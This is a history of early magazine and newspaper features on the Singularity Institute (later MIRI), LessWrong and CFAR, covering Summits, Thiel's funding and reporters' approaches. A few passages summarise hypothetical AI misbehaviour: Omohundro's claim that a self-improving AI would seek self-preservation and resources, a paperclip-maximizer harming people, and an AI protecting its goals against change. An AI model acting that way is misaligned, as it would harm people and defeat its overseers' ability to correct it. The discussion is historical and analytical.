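# Early magazine features on rationalists and the Singularity Institute, 2007–2016

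## The Singularity Institute, LessWrong and CFAR, and the articles about them

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught researcher who had left school before high school, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small American nonprofit, with two others in 2000. It was concerned with machines more intelligent than people and how to make sure they would be good for people. A yearly conference, the Singularity Summit, and a website about reasoning, LessWrong, grew up around it. In 2012 a second nonprofit, the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), began to teach reasoning in workshops. The people connected by the website and its offshoots are called rationalists. The Institute changed its name to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013.

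Between 2007 and 2016, magazines and newspapers published the first long articles about these groups for general readers. In the 1990s, reporters had already written about the Extropians, who had similar hopes. The Extropians were an early circle of transhumanists, people who want to use technology to exceed human limits such as ageing and death. A commenter in *Article about LW*, a 2012 LessWrong discussion, listed five articles about the Extropians from 1993 to 1995.

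### The ideas

The word "singularity" comes from mathematics and physics, where it marks a point past which the known laws no longer hold. The science-fiction writer and computer scientist Vernor Vinge applied it to the future of technology in 1983. In Reason's *'Technology Is at the Center'*, an interview with the investor Peter Thiel, Ronald Bailey explained the analogy by saying that physics breaks down at the centre of a black hole, and forecasts likewise break down once the world contains minds cleverer than the forecaster's. In a 1993 lecture at a NASA-sponsored symposium, Vinge predicted that people would have the means to build such minds within thirty years. In a later summary, which Centauri Dreams reprinted, he allowed that people might become the superior creatures as well as create them.

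Most people who knew the word "Singularity" had learned it from the inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) plotted technological progress as an ever-steeper curve. Kurzweil expects people to merge with their machines around 2045. Yudkowsky used the same word for something less certain and more dangerous. Abou Farman's *The Intelligent Universe* (Maisonneuve, 2010) describes him at futurist meetings, asking Kurzweil from the audience whether the Singularity would be good or bad and what anyone could do about it. Kurzweil had no answer. Yudkowsky thought the outcome depended on work done beforehand, and that a smooth curve was no reason to expect a good one. Readers of the articles have to keep the two meanings apart, which is difficult because both men's admirers used the same word and, for several years, went to the same conference.

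Yudkowsky's version rests on the idea of an intelligence explosion. If programmers build a machine about as good as they are at designing intelligent machines, it can work on its own program. The improved version is a better designer, so it finds improvements that the first one missed, and the process repeats. If each round makes the next one easier, the machine might go from roughly human ability to something far beyond it in a short time, which Yudkowsky called "foom". Much of the disagreement is about whether each round would instead make the next one harder, which would prevent such a sudden jump. Yudkowsky debated this at length with the economist Robin Hanson, his fellow blogger, in November and December 2008.

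The standard illustration of why a very capable machine might do harm comes from the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, who in 2003 imagined a superintelligence whose single top goal was to make paperclips. If it wanted as many as possible and had the power to rearrange matter, it would use the atoms in human bodies too, without any malice. In the example, the machine is superb at reaching a worthless goal, and it causes a catastrophe because it is indifferent to people.

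Yudkowsky called the remedy Friendly AI, meaning a superhuman AI whose goals are good for people. Its supporters held that the goals have to be right at the start, because afterwards the machine will protect whatever goals it has. They illustrated this with Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that would turn him into a killer because he does not now want anyone killed. By the same reasoning, a machine with good goals would not rewrite them, but neither would a machine whose goal was to make paperclips. The remaining problem is to define "good" in a form that a program can use. In 2004 Yudkowsky proposed coherent extrapolated volition, in which the machine would work out what people would want if they knew more and thought faster, and act on that, rather than follow a finished morality written by programmers. In Harper's Magazine's *Come With Us If You Want to Live* (2015), Sam Frank doubted that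 even one person's wishes would be consistent when extrapolated this way.

These ideas had a limited following among specialists when the articles appeared. Frank reported that AI researchers did not agree on whether an intelligence explosion was possible, or on whether a team of gifted rationalists would be the best defence if it was. Farman cited critics who raised the more basic objections that nobody had a proper definition of intelligence and that neuroscience was nowhere near a full understanding of the mind.

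### From a mailing list to the Singularity Summit

Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, a wiki page with the fullest dated record, dates the founding to 27 July 2000 and lists the founders as Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins. EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* lists the same three. Farman's article names a different co-founder, Tyler Emerson, which looks like a mistake, since Emerson arrived as executive director in March 2004.

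The Institute told the tax authorities that its purpose was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". In 2001 it launched a programming language, Flare, to help build one, but abandoned it in 2003. The Institute's audience in these years was mainly an email list called SL4, short for "Shock Level Four", which would have appealed to a few dozen futurists, or a few hundred at most. Its subscribers were transhumanists, Extropians and some researchers who hoped for machines with general intelligence. In February 2005 the Institute moved from Atlanta to the San Francisco Bay Area.

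Alliances with Kurzweil and Thiel then made the Institute visible. Kurzweil joined as an adviser and later sat on the board, despite Yudkowsky's low opinion of what he promoted. Farman read this as a trade in which Kurzweil gained a link to activists and the Institute gained his name and connections. Farman described Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal and early investor in Facebook, as a friend of Kurzweil's. Frank traced Thiel's involvement to a 2005 dinner at the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology think tank, where Yudkowsky met him and invited him to speak at the first Summit. That winter Thiel matched donations up to $100,000, and in February 2006 he joined the board of advisers. He or his foundation remained an important funder until 2015. He told Bailey that he gave to causes with horizons of 20 to 40 years, which were too distant for companies and too odd for governments and universities.

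The first Summit took place at Stanford University on 13 May 2006. Six more followed, one a year, in the Bay Area or New York. By 2009 the event drew more than nine hundred people, and its speakers included the philosopher David Chalmers and the mathematician Stephen Wolfram. But the institute was still small and not always well run. It reported thefts of $118,803 in 2009, and its annual revenue did not pass $1 million until 2012.

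### LessWrong, a Harry Potter novel and CFAR

The Singularity Institute's work on artificial intelligence had a practical connection to the movement for better thinking that it produced. According to LessWrong's *History of Less Wrong*, Yudkowsky found the people on his mailing list exasperating to reason with and withdrew to work on AI. When that went more slowly than he wanted, he decided to train the colleagues he lacked. In April 2003 he had already told the list that the Institute needed extremely bright programmers and that he hoped to write a book on rationality, apparently to attract them.

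The book became a group blog, Overcoming Bias, about the errors people make in judging evidence. Yudkowsky and Hanson were its main writers from November 2006. Yudkowsky's posts there, the Sequences, ran from everyday mistakes of reasoning through probability and quantum mechanics to Friendly AI. LessWrong was started from these posts in February 2009 and, according to Timelines' *Timeline of the rationality community*, opened to other people's posts on 5 March. The site quickly gained readers, and local meetups formed. The Institute was open about using the site to recruit, and many of its visiting fellows had first heard of the Institute there.

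A year later Yudkowsky reached a much wider audience with a work of fan fiction, *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, which he published in instalments from 28 February 2010 to 14 March 2015. It reimagines Harry as a scientist who investigates magic by experiment. The story brought readers to LessWrong and brought the Institute several of its larger donors. Most reporters who covered the group mentioned it.

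CFAR moved the teaching to in-person workshops. Andrew Critch, in *The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR)*, dates its founding to 2011–12 and names Anna Salamon, Julia Galef and Michael Smith as his co-founders. The Institute first used the name publicly in a progress report of May 2012. Until then the project had been called the "Rationality Group" or "Rationality Org". Jennifer Kahn (2016) reported in *The Happiness Code* that the Institute had paid for its start. CFAR says it held about 60 workshops between 2012 and early 2020, each lasting four and a half days. It began holding new ones in 2025.

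### The change of name

In May 2012 Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell, a group that evaluates charities, explained on LessWrong why GiveWell would not recommend the Institute to donors. By then the Institute had a new executive director, Luke Muehlhauser, and was about to give up most of its public work. In December 2012 it sold the Summit to Singularity University, a separate organisation with a campus at a NASA site. On 30 January 2013 the Institute announced its new name, MIRI (MIRI, 2013). Singularity University had asked for the change to prevent confusion between the two names, and the Institute's market research had favoured a name that did not sound narrow or partisan. The announcement described a "singular focus on research", with the rationality work now at CFAR and the Summit at Singularity University. A month later, in *Welcome to Intelligence.org* (2013), MIRI called the work it was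 leaving behind "movement-building".

LessWrong's traffic peaked in 2011–13. Many of its best-known writers then moved to their own blogs, and by 2016 the site was much quieter. A new team revived it in 2017, according to *A Brief History of LessWrong*.

Until the autumn of 2012, a reporter interested in the Institute could go to its Summit, hear the speakers and talk to people in the corridors. After the reorganisation, the Institute no longer ran a Summit and put less effort into outreach. But CFAR was running workshops, and in both of the later articles, Frank's and Kahn's, the reporter attends one.

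### Features and access

A news report on the renaming would have given the old name, the new name, the date and the reason, and a reader could have stopped after two paragraphs without missing much. A feature is a long article built from scenes and characters. Its writer goes somewhere, watches, and chooses which details to include, such as who was in the room, what they wore and how they talked, and which remark to end on. Frank's article describes young men lying on beanbags in MIRI's office among whiteboards covered in equations. A news report wouldn't need that detail, but in a feature it helps to sway readers, because it gives them an impression of the people before they have weighed the ideas.

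A feature depends heavily on what the reporter was allowed to see, whom the reporter could question, for how long and on what terms. At a conference, a reporter sees an organisation in public, among people it may not have chosen. Joshua Fox, who welcomed the sale of the Summit, thought that the event had always been off-topic for the Institute. If he was right, a reporter who mistook the Summit for the Institute started with the wrong picture. A reporter who approaches through a funder learns more about money and motives than about the researchers. At a party, a reporter can see how people live, but the guests may not know that anyone is taking notes. A commenter in *Article about LW* complained that a reporter for the *New York Observer* had talked to guests at a private party without saying what she did for a living. Workshops give a reporter several days in close contact with people, but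 the hosts set the programme.

The table lists by date seven articles published for general or political readers between 2007 and 2016. All draw on what a reporter saw or asked in person. Only Bailey's is printed as an interview, with a short introduction.

| Date | Outlet and title | Author | How the reporter got in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | Reason, "Technology Is at the Center" | Ronald Bailey | Met Thiel at a party for the September 2007 Summit and interviewed him between sessions |
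| Summer 2010 | Maisonneuve, "The Intelligent Universe" | Abou Farman | Went to the October 2009 Summit in New York and to a critic's talk across town |
| 28 November 2011 | *The New Yorker*, "No Death, No Taxes" | George Packer | Through Thiel, the subject of the profile |
| July 2012 | *New York Observer*, "Faith, Hope, and Singularity" | Nitasha Tiku | Through the social circle of New York's rationalists |
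| 22 October 2012 | *The Verge*, "Rapture of the Nerds" | Ben Popper | Went to the last Summit that the Institute ran |
| January 2015 | Harper's Magazine, "Come With Us If You Want to Live" | Sam Frank | Met a former president of the Institute at a 2013 conference, then visited MIRI and attended a CFAR workshop |
| January 2016 | *The New York Times Magazine*, "The Happiness Code" | Jennifer Kahn | Took part in a CFAR workshop |

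The dates are those of publication, and some of the reporting is much older. Frank visited MIRI in the summer of 2013, the year it changed its name, about eighteen months before *Harper's* published the article in 2015.

This list is a selection, with at least one article for each way into the subject. Other reporters wrote about the same subjects. For example, The Independent's *Revenge of the nerds* opens at the 2010 Summit reception hosted by Michael Vassar, the Institute's president.

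## Reports from Singularity Summits and other conferences, 2007–2012

The Singularity Summit was the easiest way for a reporter to reach the Singularity Institute. The list of speakers was public, and anyone with a ticket could talk to people in the corridors. Tickets became expensive over time. Admission was free in 2006, and 1,300 people came, according to Abate (2007) in *Public meeting will re-examine future of artificial intelligence*, a preview for the *San Francisco Chronicle*. In 2007 the Institute charged $50. Its executive director, Emerson (2007), told the SL4 mailing list in *The Singularity Summit 2007, September 8th-9th, San Francisco, CA* that it kept the price low to raise awareness, and that an event of this kind would normally cost hundreds of dollars. A weekend ticket cost $498 in 2009 and $795 in 2012. The higher prices partly explain why some reporters found the later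 audiences successful and well connected.

### San Francisco, September 2007

The second Summit took place on 8 and 9 September 2007 at the Palace of Fine Arts, in a theatre with 962 seats. Attendance is uncertain. Omohundro (2007), one of the speakers, reported about 1,000 people in *The Singularity Summit 2007*, including representatives of more than 40 media outlets. Bailey (2007) reported about 600 in *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?*

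The Associated Press sent out a short report, and the blog post *I think I saw this movie* (2007) reprinted its opening. The report moves quickly from black holes to self-programming computers and brain implants, and quotes Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, as saying "We and our world won't be us anymore". MIRI's *Singularity Summit*, the Institute's list of talks, gives the title of his talk as "The Singularity: A Period Not An Event", so he was probably describing something more gradual than the quotation suggests.

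Bailey's much longer report for the magazine Reason carefully recounts a talk in which Yudkowsky distinguished three ideas that were all called the Singularity: Vinge's unforeseeable future, Kurzweil's accelerating curve, and the intelligence explosion, which he traced to the mathematician I. J. Good. He told the audience that none of the three implies or requires the others, although they support each other. He also said that a mind running a million times faster than a human brain would do a year's thinking every 31 seconds. Bailey published this account two days after the Summit closed, but several later reporters still conflated the three ideas.

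Bailey also reported disagreements among the speakers. Peter Norvig, Google's director of research, doubted that overall progress was speeding up. He said that world output had grown at a steady 1.6 per cent a year for a century, and that life expectancy showed no acceleration either. Kurzweil, who appeared by video link, replied that his claim was mainly about information technology, and that output figures miss improvements in what people buy. Bailey thought this was an excellent point and compared an Apple II, which cost $2,275 in 1977, with a new iMac at $1,149.

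Omohundro argued that a self-improving AI would be a worry even if its makers meant well, because it would behave like the perfectly rational agent of economic theory. Whatever its goals, it would have drives to use resources efficiently, preserve itself, acquire more resources and look for new ways to reach those goals. The drive to acquire resources would make it a dangerous competitor. He proposed teaching it the best human values, but other speakers saw a difficulty with fixing any set of values permanently. J. Storrs Hall imagined judges applying the Code of Hammurabi to the Enron scandal. Yudkowsky asked what values the ancient Greeks would have put into an AI. Such an AI would presumably have vetoed a civilisation that outlawed slavery and gave women rights.

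Bailey was open about his politics. When James Hughes, a transhumanist, suggested that perhaps only governments should own such machines, Bailey objected that governments can themselves be "superhuman psychopaths". He concluded that readers should support the Institute's efforts to create a friendly AI first, but he had not described any such efforts. He reported two days of argument without including any remarks from the audience, and he did not say how many people the Institute employed or what they did day to day.

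Abate's preview has slightly more about the organisation. Emerson told him that Christine Peterson of the Foresight Institute had invited Thiel to the dinner with Yudkowsky. Thiel declined to disclose how much he had given. Abate also called Kurzweil's book the "unofficial bible" of the movement.

### New York, October 2009

The fourth Summit, at the 92nd Street Y in Manhattan, is the best one for comparing reporters because several writers with different tastes attended the same two days. Ari Schulman, who had already written an essay arguing that minds are not like computers, blogged from the hall for The New Atlantis (2009), a journal about technology and society. Courtney Boyd Myers looked for the business angle for Forbes in *Machine Intelligence* (2009). Bailey returned and wrote *Will Our Robot Overlords Be Friendly?* for Reason. A cartoonist who had drawn a comic about the Singularity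 came by invitation and reviewed the weekend in Dresden Codak's *Singularity Summit* (2009). Farman attended for the magazine Maisonneuve.

The reports differed on how the organisers treated Kurzweil. Schulman, in The New Atlantis, describes a master of ceremonies who told the audience that Kurzweil was the reason they were all there. A few people tried and failed to start a standing ovation. Kurzweil then spoke without a prepared talk and ran twenty minutes over, the only speaker to do so that day. Schulman compared him to a king coming down after the play to give his judgment. Myers reported "wild applause". The cartoonist, who admired the research behind Kurzweil's talks, noticed that the organisers did not present him as the movement's leader and seemed to promote other speakers instead.

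They also disagreed about Yudkowsky. Dresden Codak described him as clever and funny on cognitive bias, and said he asked the audience questions that exposed their own errors. Schulman found everything Yudkowsky said condescending and sensed that the audience was uncomfortable with him, but warned readers that he was uncomfortable too.

The two reporters differ more seriously on the opening talk, in which Anna Salamon presented the Institute's case. Bailey reported her warning that minds smarter than ours might get rid of us because our matter was not arranged in the best way for their goals. Later in the weekend she compared controlling an intelligence explosion to putting a leash on an exploding atomic bomb. Schulman, who was having computer trouble that morning, dismissed her opening in The New Atlantis as a fairly standard speech about promise and peril, with the emphasis on promise,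 and judged it "not of particular note". He missed the Institute's central claim, which Bailey had the advantage of having heard in 2007.

Thiel asked the audience to vote by show of hands on which of seven scenarios worried them most, and Bailey estimated the votes by eye for Reason. His estimates may be the most informative thing anyone recorded that weekend.

| Scenario | Share of hands, as Bailey estimated it |
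|---|---|
| Biological terrorism | 30% |
| The Singularity takes too long to arrive | 30% |
| A nuclear war between Israel and Iran that spreads | 25% |
| A totalitarian world state | 10% |
| The Singularity arrives and robots kill everyone | 5% |
| Runaway nanotechnology | 5% |
| Runaway global warming | 5% |

The figures are rough, since they add up to 110 per cent, but perhaps one person in twenty at the Institute's own conference put first the kind of danger that the Institute existed to prevent. About six times as many feared that the Singularity would be late. Thiel may have lowered the vote for robots by calling it the Skynet scenario, after the *Terminator* films, when Yudkowsky was telling the same audience that killer robots from the cinema were a vivid but baseless fear. Still, the gap is large, and a reporter who assumed that the Institute was working towards what its audience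 hoped for would have badly misunderstood it.

Myers came close to doing so. She defines the Singularity as the point at which machine intelligence "melds with and surpasses" human intelligence, which is Kurzweil's version, and mentions neither Yudkowsky nor Friendly AI. She describes the Institute as the host of the event and the recipient of more than $100,000 from Thiel. She is better on who came and why. Two hedge fund managers had flown in from London because they considered the Singularity vital to their long-term investments, and an insurance agent wanted to know what would happen to collision cover once cars drove themselves. The sceptic she quotes is Ariel Rabkin, a doctoral student in computer science at Berkeley, who had not attended and said that nobody he worked with ever mentioned the subject. His remark was useful evidence about the Institute's standing among computer scientists,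 although it came from one student. The cartoonist heard sceptics at the event too, including AI researchers who argued from the stage that belief in the Singularity was just a bias to which futurists are prone.

The blog post *Singularity Summit Postscript* (2009) reprinted Schulman's final verdict that the organisers had chosen the wrong format for their audience. They ran a punctual academic conference of short lectures and slides, but attendees were liveliest in the breaks, when they crowded around the well-known speakers. Many had met the subject only on the internet and were excited to be among others who shared their interest, and many were frustrated that they could not ask questions. He decided that this was a movement rather than a science or an academic discipline, "one with goals it seeks to accomplish."

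His notes give some support for this. When a moderator suggested retraining scientists to work on AI, the audience broke into what The New Atlantis calls rapturous applause. Some of the frustration, though, came with conferences in general. The New Atlantis reports that at another futurist gathering, apparently in June 2010, speakers in a college lecture hall had to look over their shoulders to see their own slides, and that during one of the technical failures a woman in the audience told her friend "I hate technology". It adds that the organisers skipped every question session because they were running late.

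### "The Intelligent Universe"

Farman's article in Maisonneuve, published the following summer, also treats the Singularity as a movement, but he had had months to think about why anyone would join it. He begins by asking the reader to look at the universe from the point of view of Intelligence. In this story, which Kurzweil's book tells, Intelligence has progressed from rocks to cells, people and circuits, and is about to spread through space and wake all the matter it finds. Farman describes the story's effect on believers using Edmund Burke's idea of the sublime, which inspires terror and awe at once. He finds the same mixture of dread and excitement in the early discussions on the SL4 mailing list.

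The article's history centres on the quarrel between Yudkowsky and Kurzweil. Yudkowsky complained that Kurzweil's "pseudo-Singularity" depended on the predictions being inevitable, and that it offered only luxuries such as superintelligent servants. Farman concludes that Yudkowsky, who wanted people to intervene, was calling for a movement led by rationalists and scientists. He also thinks that Yudkowsky was trying to get noticed, and points out that a paper on Friendly AI appeared to coincide with the film *I, Robot*. By 2009 the movement had activists, blogs, T-shirts and dedicated critics. Michael Anissimov, one of the Summit's organisers, wrote on his blog that people probably had no choice about joining the revolution, since superintelligence would affect everyone.

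Farman found most of his scenes in the corridors. Outside the building he met Giulio Prisco, an Italian transhumanist trained in theoretical physics, who had flown over to make what he called a political statement. Before leaving home, Prisco had published a post titled "I am a Singularitarian who does not believe in the Singularity". He was tired of "demonization". He would argue with people who told him the Singularity was impossible or undesirable, but he would not accept being treated as a naive science-fiction fan with no grasp of politics, because he had grown up with Marxism and knew that technology was political.

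The NYC Future Salon had put on a rival session with one such critic in the back room of a bar seventy blocks to the south. Jamais Cascio of the Institute for the Future, a research group, had spoken at the 2007 Summit and had since lost patience with what he called the "Singularity mythology". He took the drug modafinil to stay alert and expected intelligent machines soon, but he objected to the idea of a greater mind that people would merge into. He thought that many of its proponents disliked the body and the messiness of dealing with other people. He also argued that an artificial general intelligence will have politics, like any other software, because people write the code.

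Farman shares this view and applies it to the Institute's favourite example, Gandhi and the pill. When Farman described some destructive alliances between people and machines, Vassar rebuked him for anthropomorphism, or crediting machines with human traits. Farman replies in the article that nothing could be more anthropomorphic than giving a machine Gandhi's values. The example also leaves out how Gandhi came by those values and what happened in India around him. Farman thought that men like Kurzweil, who advised the US Defense Department, and Thiel, whose politics he disliked, would choose the machine's values. The Institute could have replied that the rule against anthropomorphism applied to predicting machines' behaviour, not to choosing their goals, and that an engineer can intend a machine to have humane goals without assuming that it will think like a human being. It had no comparable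 answer to the question of who would choose those goals.

Ben Goertzel, an AI developer whom Farman introduces as a researcher at the Institute, said people would become obsolete in the way that ants and pigs are, still existing but no longer the most interesting creatures around. He hoped that some humans would go on existing as they were, but if it came to a choice, he said, "I wouldn't hesitate to annihilate myself in favour of some amazing superbeing". Farman generalizes from this that the Singularity's version of utopia depends on human beings becoming obsolete rather than better. The quotation is poor support for that claim. In the same article, Farman describes Yudkowsky's project as beginning from the fear that a machine might destroy human lives and everything else people care about. Goertzel spoke for himself, and readers could not tell how far the Institute agreed.

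Farman's article ends by discussing purpose. In 1874 the naturalist John Tyndall promised that science would take the whole of cosmology away from theology. Scientists have since stopped looking for a reason why we are here, leaving a small planet in an empty universe that will eventually die of heat or cold. Farman adds that the political disappointments of the twentieth century and the years since have left little faith in the state or in social reform. In his book, Kurzweil puts people back at the centre by declaring that the universe has the same purpose as our lives, to move towards greater intelligence and knowledge. This may give people who have lost faith in social change hope that they can improve the world by rearranging atoms.

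This explanation is the most ambitious in the conference reports. It may well fit Kurzweil's readers, but almost all of the evidence for it comes from Kurzweil's own writing. Farman does not report asking anyone at the Summit whether a lack of purpose had brought them there, and the people he talked to gave other reasons, such as Prisco's wish to show support for a group under attack.

### The New York Times feature of June 2010

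In June 2010 *The New York Times* ran a long article on the subject in its Sunday business section, Ashlee Vance's "In the Singularity Movement, Humans Are So Yesterday". Silicon Valley Watcher noted it at the time in *Is "The Singularity" The Elite Geeks' Version Of "The Rapture"?* Vance wrote about Kurzweil, his plan to live for hundreds of years and bring back his dead father, and Singularity University, where executives and investors competed for places on courses costing up to $25,000.

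The newspaper article annoyed the science writer John Horgan. In *Singularity Schtick*, published by Scientific American, he called it a "puff piece" on a "cult", adding that "cult" was his word and not the newspaper's. He objected mainly to what he saw as its implicit argument, that ideas with so many clever and successful supporters must deserve to be taken seriously. Horgan knew clever and successful Catholics and Buddhists too, and did not find resurrection or reincarnation any more credible because of them. He also disputed Kurzweil's scientific reasoning that the brain's design must be manageable because the compressed genome is only about 50 million bytes. He replied that researchers in genetics and neuroscience had spent a decade or more finding deeper layers of complexity, and that few medical treatments had come of it.

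Readers on LessWrong disliked the article for nearly the opposite reason. One thought it mixed up different ideas of the Singularity, focused far too much on Kurzweil and his diet, and strengthened the impression that the whole thing was a religion for geeks. Another wondered whether the Institute should drop the word "singularity", which had become too closely tied to utopian storytelling to describe its work. A third replied that the Institute would then have to change its own name, which it did in 2013. But one commenter found the piece better than earlier mainstream articles because Vance had at least written with some respect for the idea.

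Horgan objected that Vance had been too easy on Kurzweil's claims, while the LessWrong readers objected that these were not their claims. Both complaints can be right, so criticism from both sides does not show that Vance was fair to both. Horgan and the readers agreed that the article was mostly about Kurzweil. A commenter who searched the text for "Singularity Institute" and "Yudkowsky" found neither. Anyone who finished the article thinking that the Singularity was a cult would have formed that opinion about a group that did not include the Institute, and might then have applied it to the Institute because it had "Singularity" in its name.

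Horgan himself had made that mistake. In a later interview, *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, he admitted that their 2008 conversation on the video site Bloggingheads had gone badly because he took Yudkowsky for a disciple of Kurzweil's. Yudkowsky then listed his differences with Kurzweil. He did not believe that a graph of computing power could predict when AI would arrive, that people merging with machines would produce the first superhuman minds, or that things would turn out well by default. He said he had stopped using the word "Singularity" because it had too many incompatible meanings.

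Horgan described the 2008 Summit as a revival meeting for the faithful. But he was there as a speaker, and MIRI lists him on the programme debating Kurzweil. His role complicates the comparison, since revival meetings rarely invite critics to speak.

### The Summits of 2010 and 2012

The Independent attended the reception before the 2010 Summit, held in a San Francisco apartment that Thiel had lent for the evening. Vassar told the reporter that either robots would kill everyone you love or you would live forever. This made the outcome sound like a matter of chance, whereas the Institute held that it depended on careful work done beforehand. The guests were divided about the Singularity. Stewart Brand, who had founded the *Whole Earth Catalog*, said that people had "correctly" called the idea the Rapture of the Nerds. Goertzel said he would be among the people least shocked if it arrived by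 2015, but would also not be amazed if it took until 2100.

Demis Hassabis, then a neuroscientist in London, told the paper that he was interested in the Singularity but did not count himself a believer, and found it "a bit Californian". He thought the field was so far from anything dangerous that it needed much more work before anyone could analyse the dangers properly. In a short profile at the end of the article, he mentioned that he wanted to set up a laboratory where computer scientists and neuroscientists would work together. That same year he co-founded DeepMind, which Google later bought. The reporter gave him about as much space as a man who played "House of the Rising Sun" on jets of water. No one could have known then that Hassabis would become one of the most consequential people there, because a two-day conference with dozens of people gives a reporter little to rank them by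 except fame and how well they talk.

*The Verge* sent Ben Popper to the last Summit the Institute ran, in October 2012. The headline began with "Rapture of the nerds" and asked whether people would become gods or die out. Lifeboat Foundation (2012) reprinted the opening, which is set in the Masonic Temple on Nob Hill. Julia Galef, CFAR's president, stands in front of a huge picture from the film *Blade Runner* of a dying android with blood on his face, holding a white dove. She tells the audience that humans are in a similar position, in that we have learned from science that we are survival machines built by our genes, yet still feel that our lives have meaning. Popper then contrasts an audience whose careers are based on data with a conversation that kept returning to life's unanswerable questions.

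The scene is accurate but incomplete, and Galef did choose the picture. The same programme included talks by Norvig on probabilistic logic, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman on errors of judgment and Carl Zimmer on viruses. Popper mentioned the first two before moving on to the meaning of life. He also quoted a first-time attendee who called Kurzweil's entrance "definitely a Jesus moment". A LessWrong commenter protested that one newcomer's remark was helping to link rationality with religion in readers' minds. The protest was reasonable, since the remark described how the entrance felt to one attendee, and three years earlier Schulman had seen an attempted ovation for Kurzweil fail.

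Popper's conclusion was more careful. He did not come away from the weekend thinking the Institute was an apocalyptic cult, although he judged that it used fear to raise support. A weekend of public talks could not have shown whether it was one, because whether a group controls its members depends on what happens to them during the rest of the year, for example if they disagree or want to leave.

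R. U. Sirius, who had edited the cyberculture magazine *Mondo 2000*, gives an unusual account of a corridor interview from the interviewee's side. He recalls that Popper, the reporter, came up to him at the end of the first day and asked what he thought. Sirius answered that it had been pretty interesting. He realized only after driving home, too late for the interview, that he had serious doubts about letting clever engineers impose their limited idea of humanity on everything else.

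Another account of that weekend, Mic's *Human Immortality*, opens by attributing one vision of the future to the speakers, in which everyone lives forever, poverty and violence are things of the past, and people fuse with machines. The list of talks does not support this. Steven Pinker spoke on the history of violence, Temple Grandin on how different people think, and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell on AI and "the barrier of meaning".

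### Beyond the programme

MIRI's list of talks also shows how few were given by the Institute's own people. It has 31 entries for 2009. Salamon gave two of the talks, Yudkowsky gave one and joined a panel, and Vassar gave the introduction. Of the 17 entries for 2012, the only one by a member of staff was by the Institute's director, Luke Muehlhauser. The list has no talk by Yudkowsky for 2008 or 2012, so a reporter could have heard the whole programme in either year without hearing the Institute's best-known thinker. Anyone can still check what the speakers said against the recordings and transcripts on the same page, but nobody can check the hallway conversations, where the reporters found most of their memorable quotations.

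The reporters missed some of what was going on at the time. In the same year that Schulman admired how smoothly the Institute ran a conference, it reported the thefts it had suffered. LessWrong had opened that March, but the reports by Farman, Myers and Bailey on the October Summit do not mention it. The clearest case comes from the closing panel, which Schulman described in The New Atlantis. The moderator asked the panellists what they would work on if not the Singularity, and Yudkowsky said that he would study human rationality. "If only he would", Schulman added in brackets. Yudkowsky had by then spent almost three years writing about little else, and many people were discussing his work on LessWrong.

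Those people also attended the Summits, but only someone who already knew them could easily pick them out of an audience of hundreds. In *Singularity Summit 2012*, a post urging readers to attend, the science blogger Razib Khan (2012) looked forward to the speakers and mentioned that he had "a lot of socializing to do" because he had not seen his friends from Berkeley's LessWrong community since the summer of 2011.

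## A profile of Peter Thiel and a cover story on New York's rationalists, 2011–2012

In 2011 and 2012, two reporters wrote about the Singularity Institute as part of a larger subject, without starting from a Summit. George Packer of *The New Yorker* covered it in a profile of Peter Thiel, its largest donor, and his ideas. Nitasha Tiku of the *New York Observer*, who later covered AI companies for *The Washington Post*, included it in a cover story on the social scene of New Yorkers who attended LessWrong meetups and each other's parties.

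### Packer's profile of Thiel

"No Death, No Taxes" appeared in the issue of 28 November 2011. The title reverses the saying that nothing is certain except death and taxes, both of which Thiel objected to. *New Yorker Profiles Hedge Fund Tech Maestro Peter Thiel*, an advance notice on the trade site HedgeCo.net, quotes the manifesto of his venture-capital firm, Founders Fund: "We wanted flying cars, instead we got 140 characters." Twitter posts were then limited to 140 characters. Thiel thought this failure of imagination explained many of America's problems, including the collapse of manufacturing, stagnant wages and the growth of the financial sector. As he put it, "You have dizzying change where there's no progress."

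The profile presents the Institute as something Thiel paid for. The Atlantic Wire's *Peter Thiel Stutters, Wants to Live Forever* (2011), a mocking summary of the profile, starts with his refusal to believe in death, then covers his money for "sea-steading", or building colonies at sea that no government controls, and his "big check" for the Institute. Packer himself described the Institute soberly, writing that it "is preparing for the moment when a machine can make a smarter version" of itself.

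This one-line account of the intelligence explosion is better than what most of the conference reporters wrote. It keeps to Yudkowsky's version and leaves out Kurzweil's. But it gives no hint of why anyone would need to prepare, and readers could easily mistake it for another of Thiel's escape plans because it appears next to colonies at sea and a cure for death.

Packer described Yudkowsky's Harry Potter story as a thousand-page online "fanfic" that tries to explain Harry's wizardry through the scientific method. The description is fair, but it makes the story sound like a hobby, when it was one of the Institute's main recruiting tools.

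Writers who profile a patron use the causes he supports as evidence about him, and the impression those causes make depends on which ones are listed together. A later speaker biography of Thiel from SMU, a university in Texas, also lists the Institute among his causes, but after the Committee to Protect Journalists and the Human Rights Foundation, under the heading of promoting "freedom in all its forms". Beside them it looks like ordinary philanthropy, even with the Seasteading Institute in the same list. The biography describes the Singularity Institute's work only as "artificial intelligence research", so a reader would not learn that the researchers were worried about artificial intelligence.

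Packer wrote about Thiel again in his book *The Unwinding* (2013). The New York Review of Books quotes a remark from the book that libertarianism had the "prestige of abstract logic behind it", in an account of Thiel's solitary childhood, when he attended seven elementary schools, played competitive chess and read Tolkien's trilogy ten times. The remark may also help explain why the Institute appealed to him, since its case rested on a chain of reasoning about machines nobody had built. In Harper's in 2015, Sam Frank called him "a heterodox contrarian, a Manichaean libertarian, a reactionary futurist".

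Thiel thought progress had stalled, yet he funded an organisation named after runaway progress. LessWrong members who discussed this the following summer did not find it odd. One wrote that Thiel's position was "antisingularity" only in Kurzweil's sense of the word, and that nearly everyone at the Institute might be "antisingularity" in that sense too. Slow progress in recent decades is evidence against Kurzweil's view that progress keeps accelerating. It is much weaker evidence against an intelligence explosion, which could follow a long period of stagnation if someone eventually built a machine able to improve itself.

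### Thiel's own explanation in *Reason*

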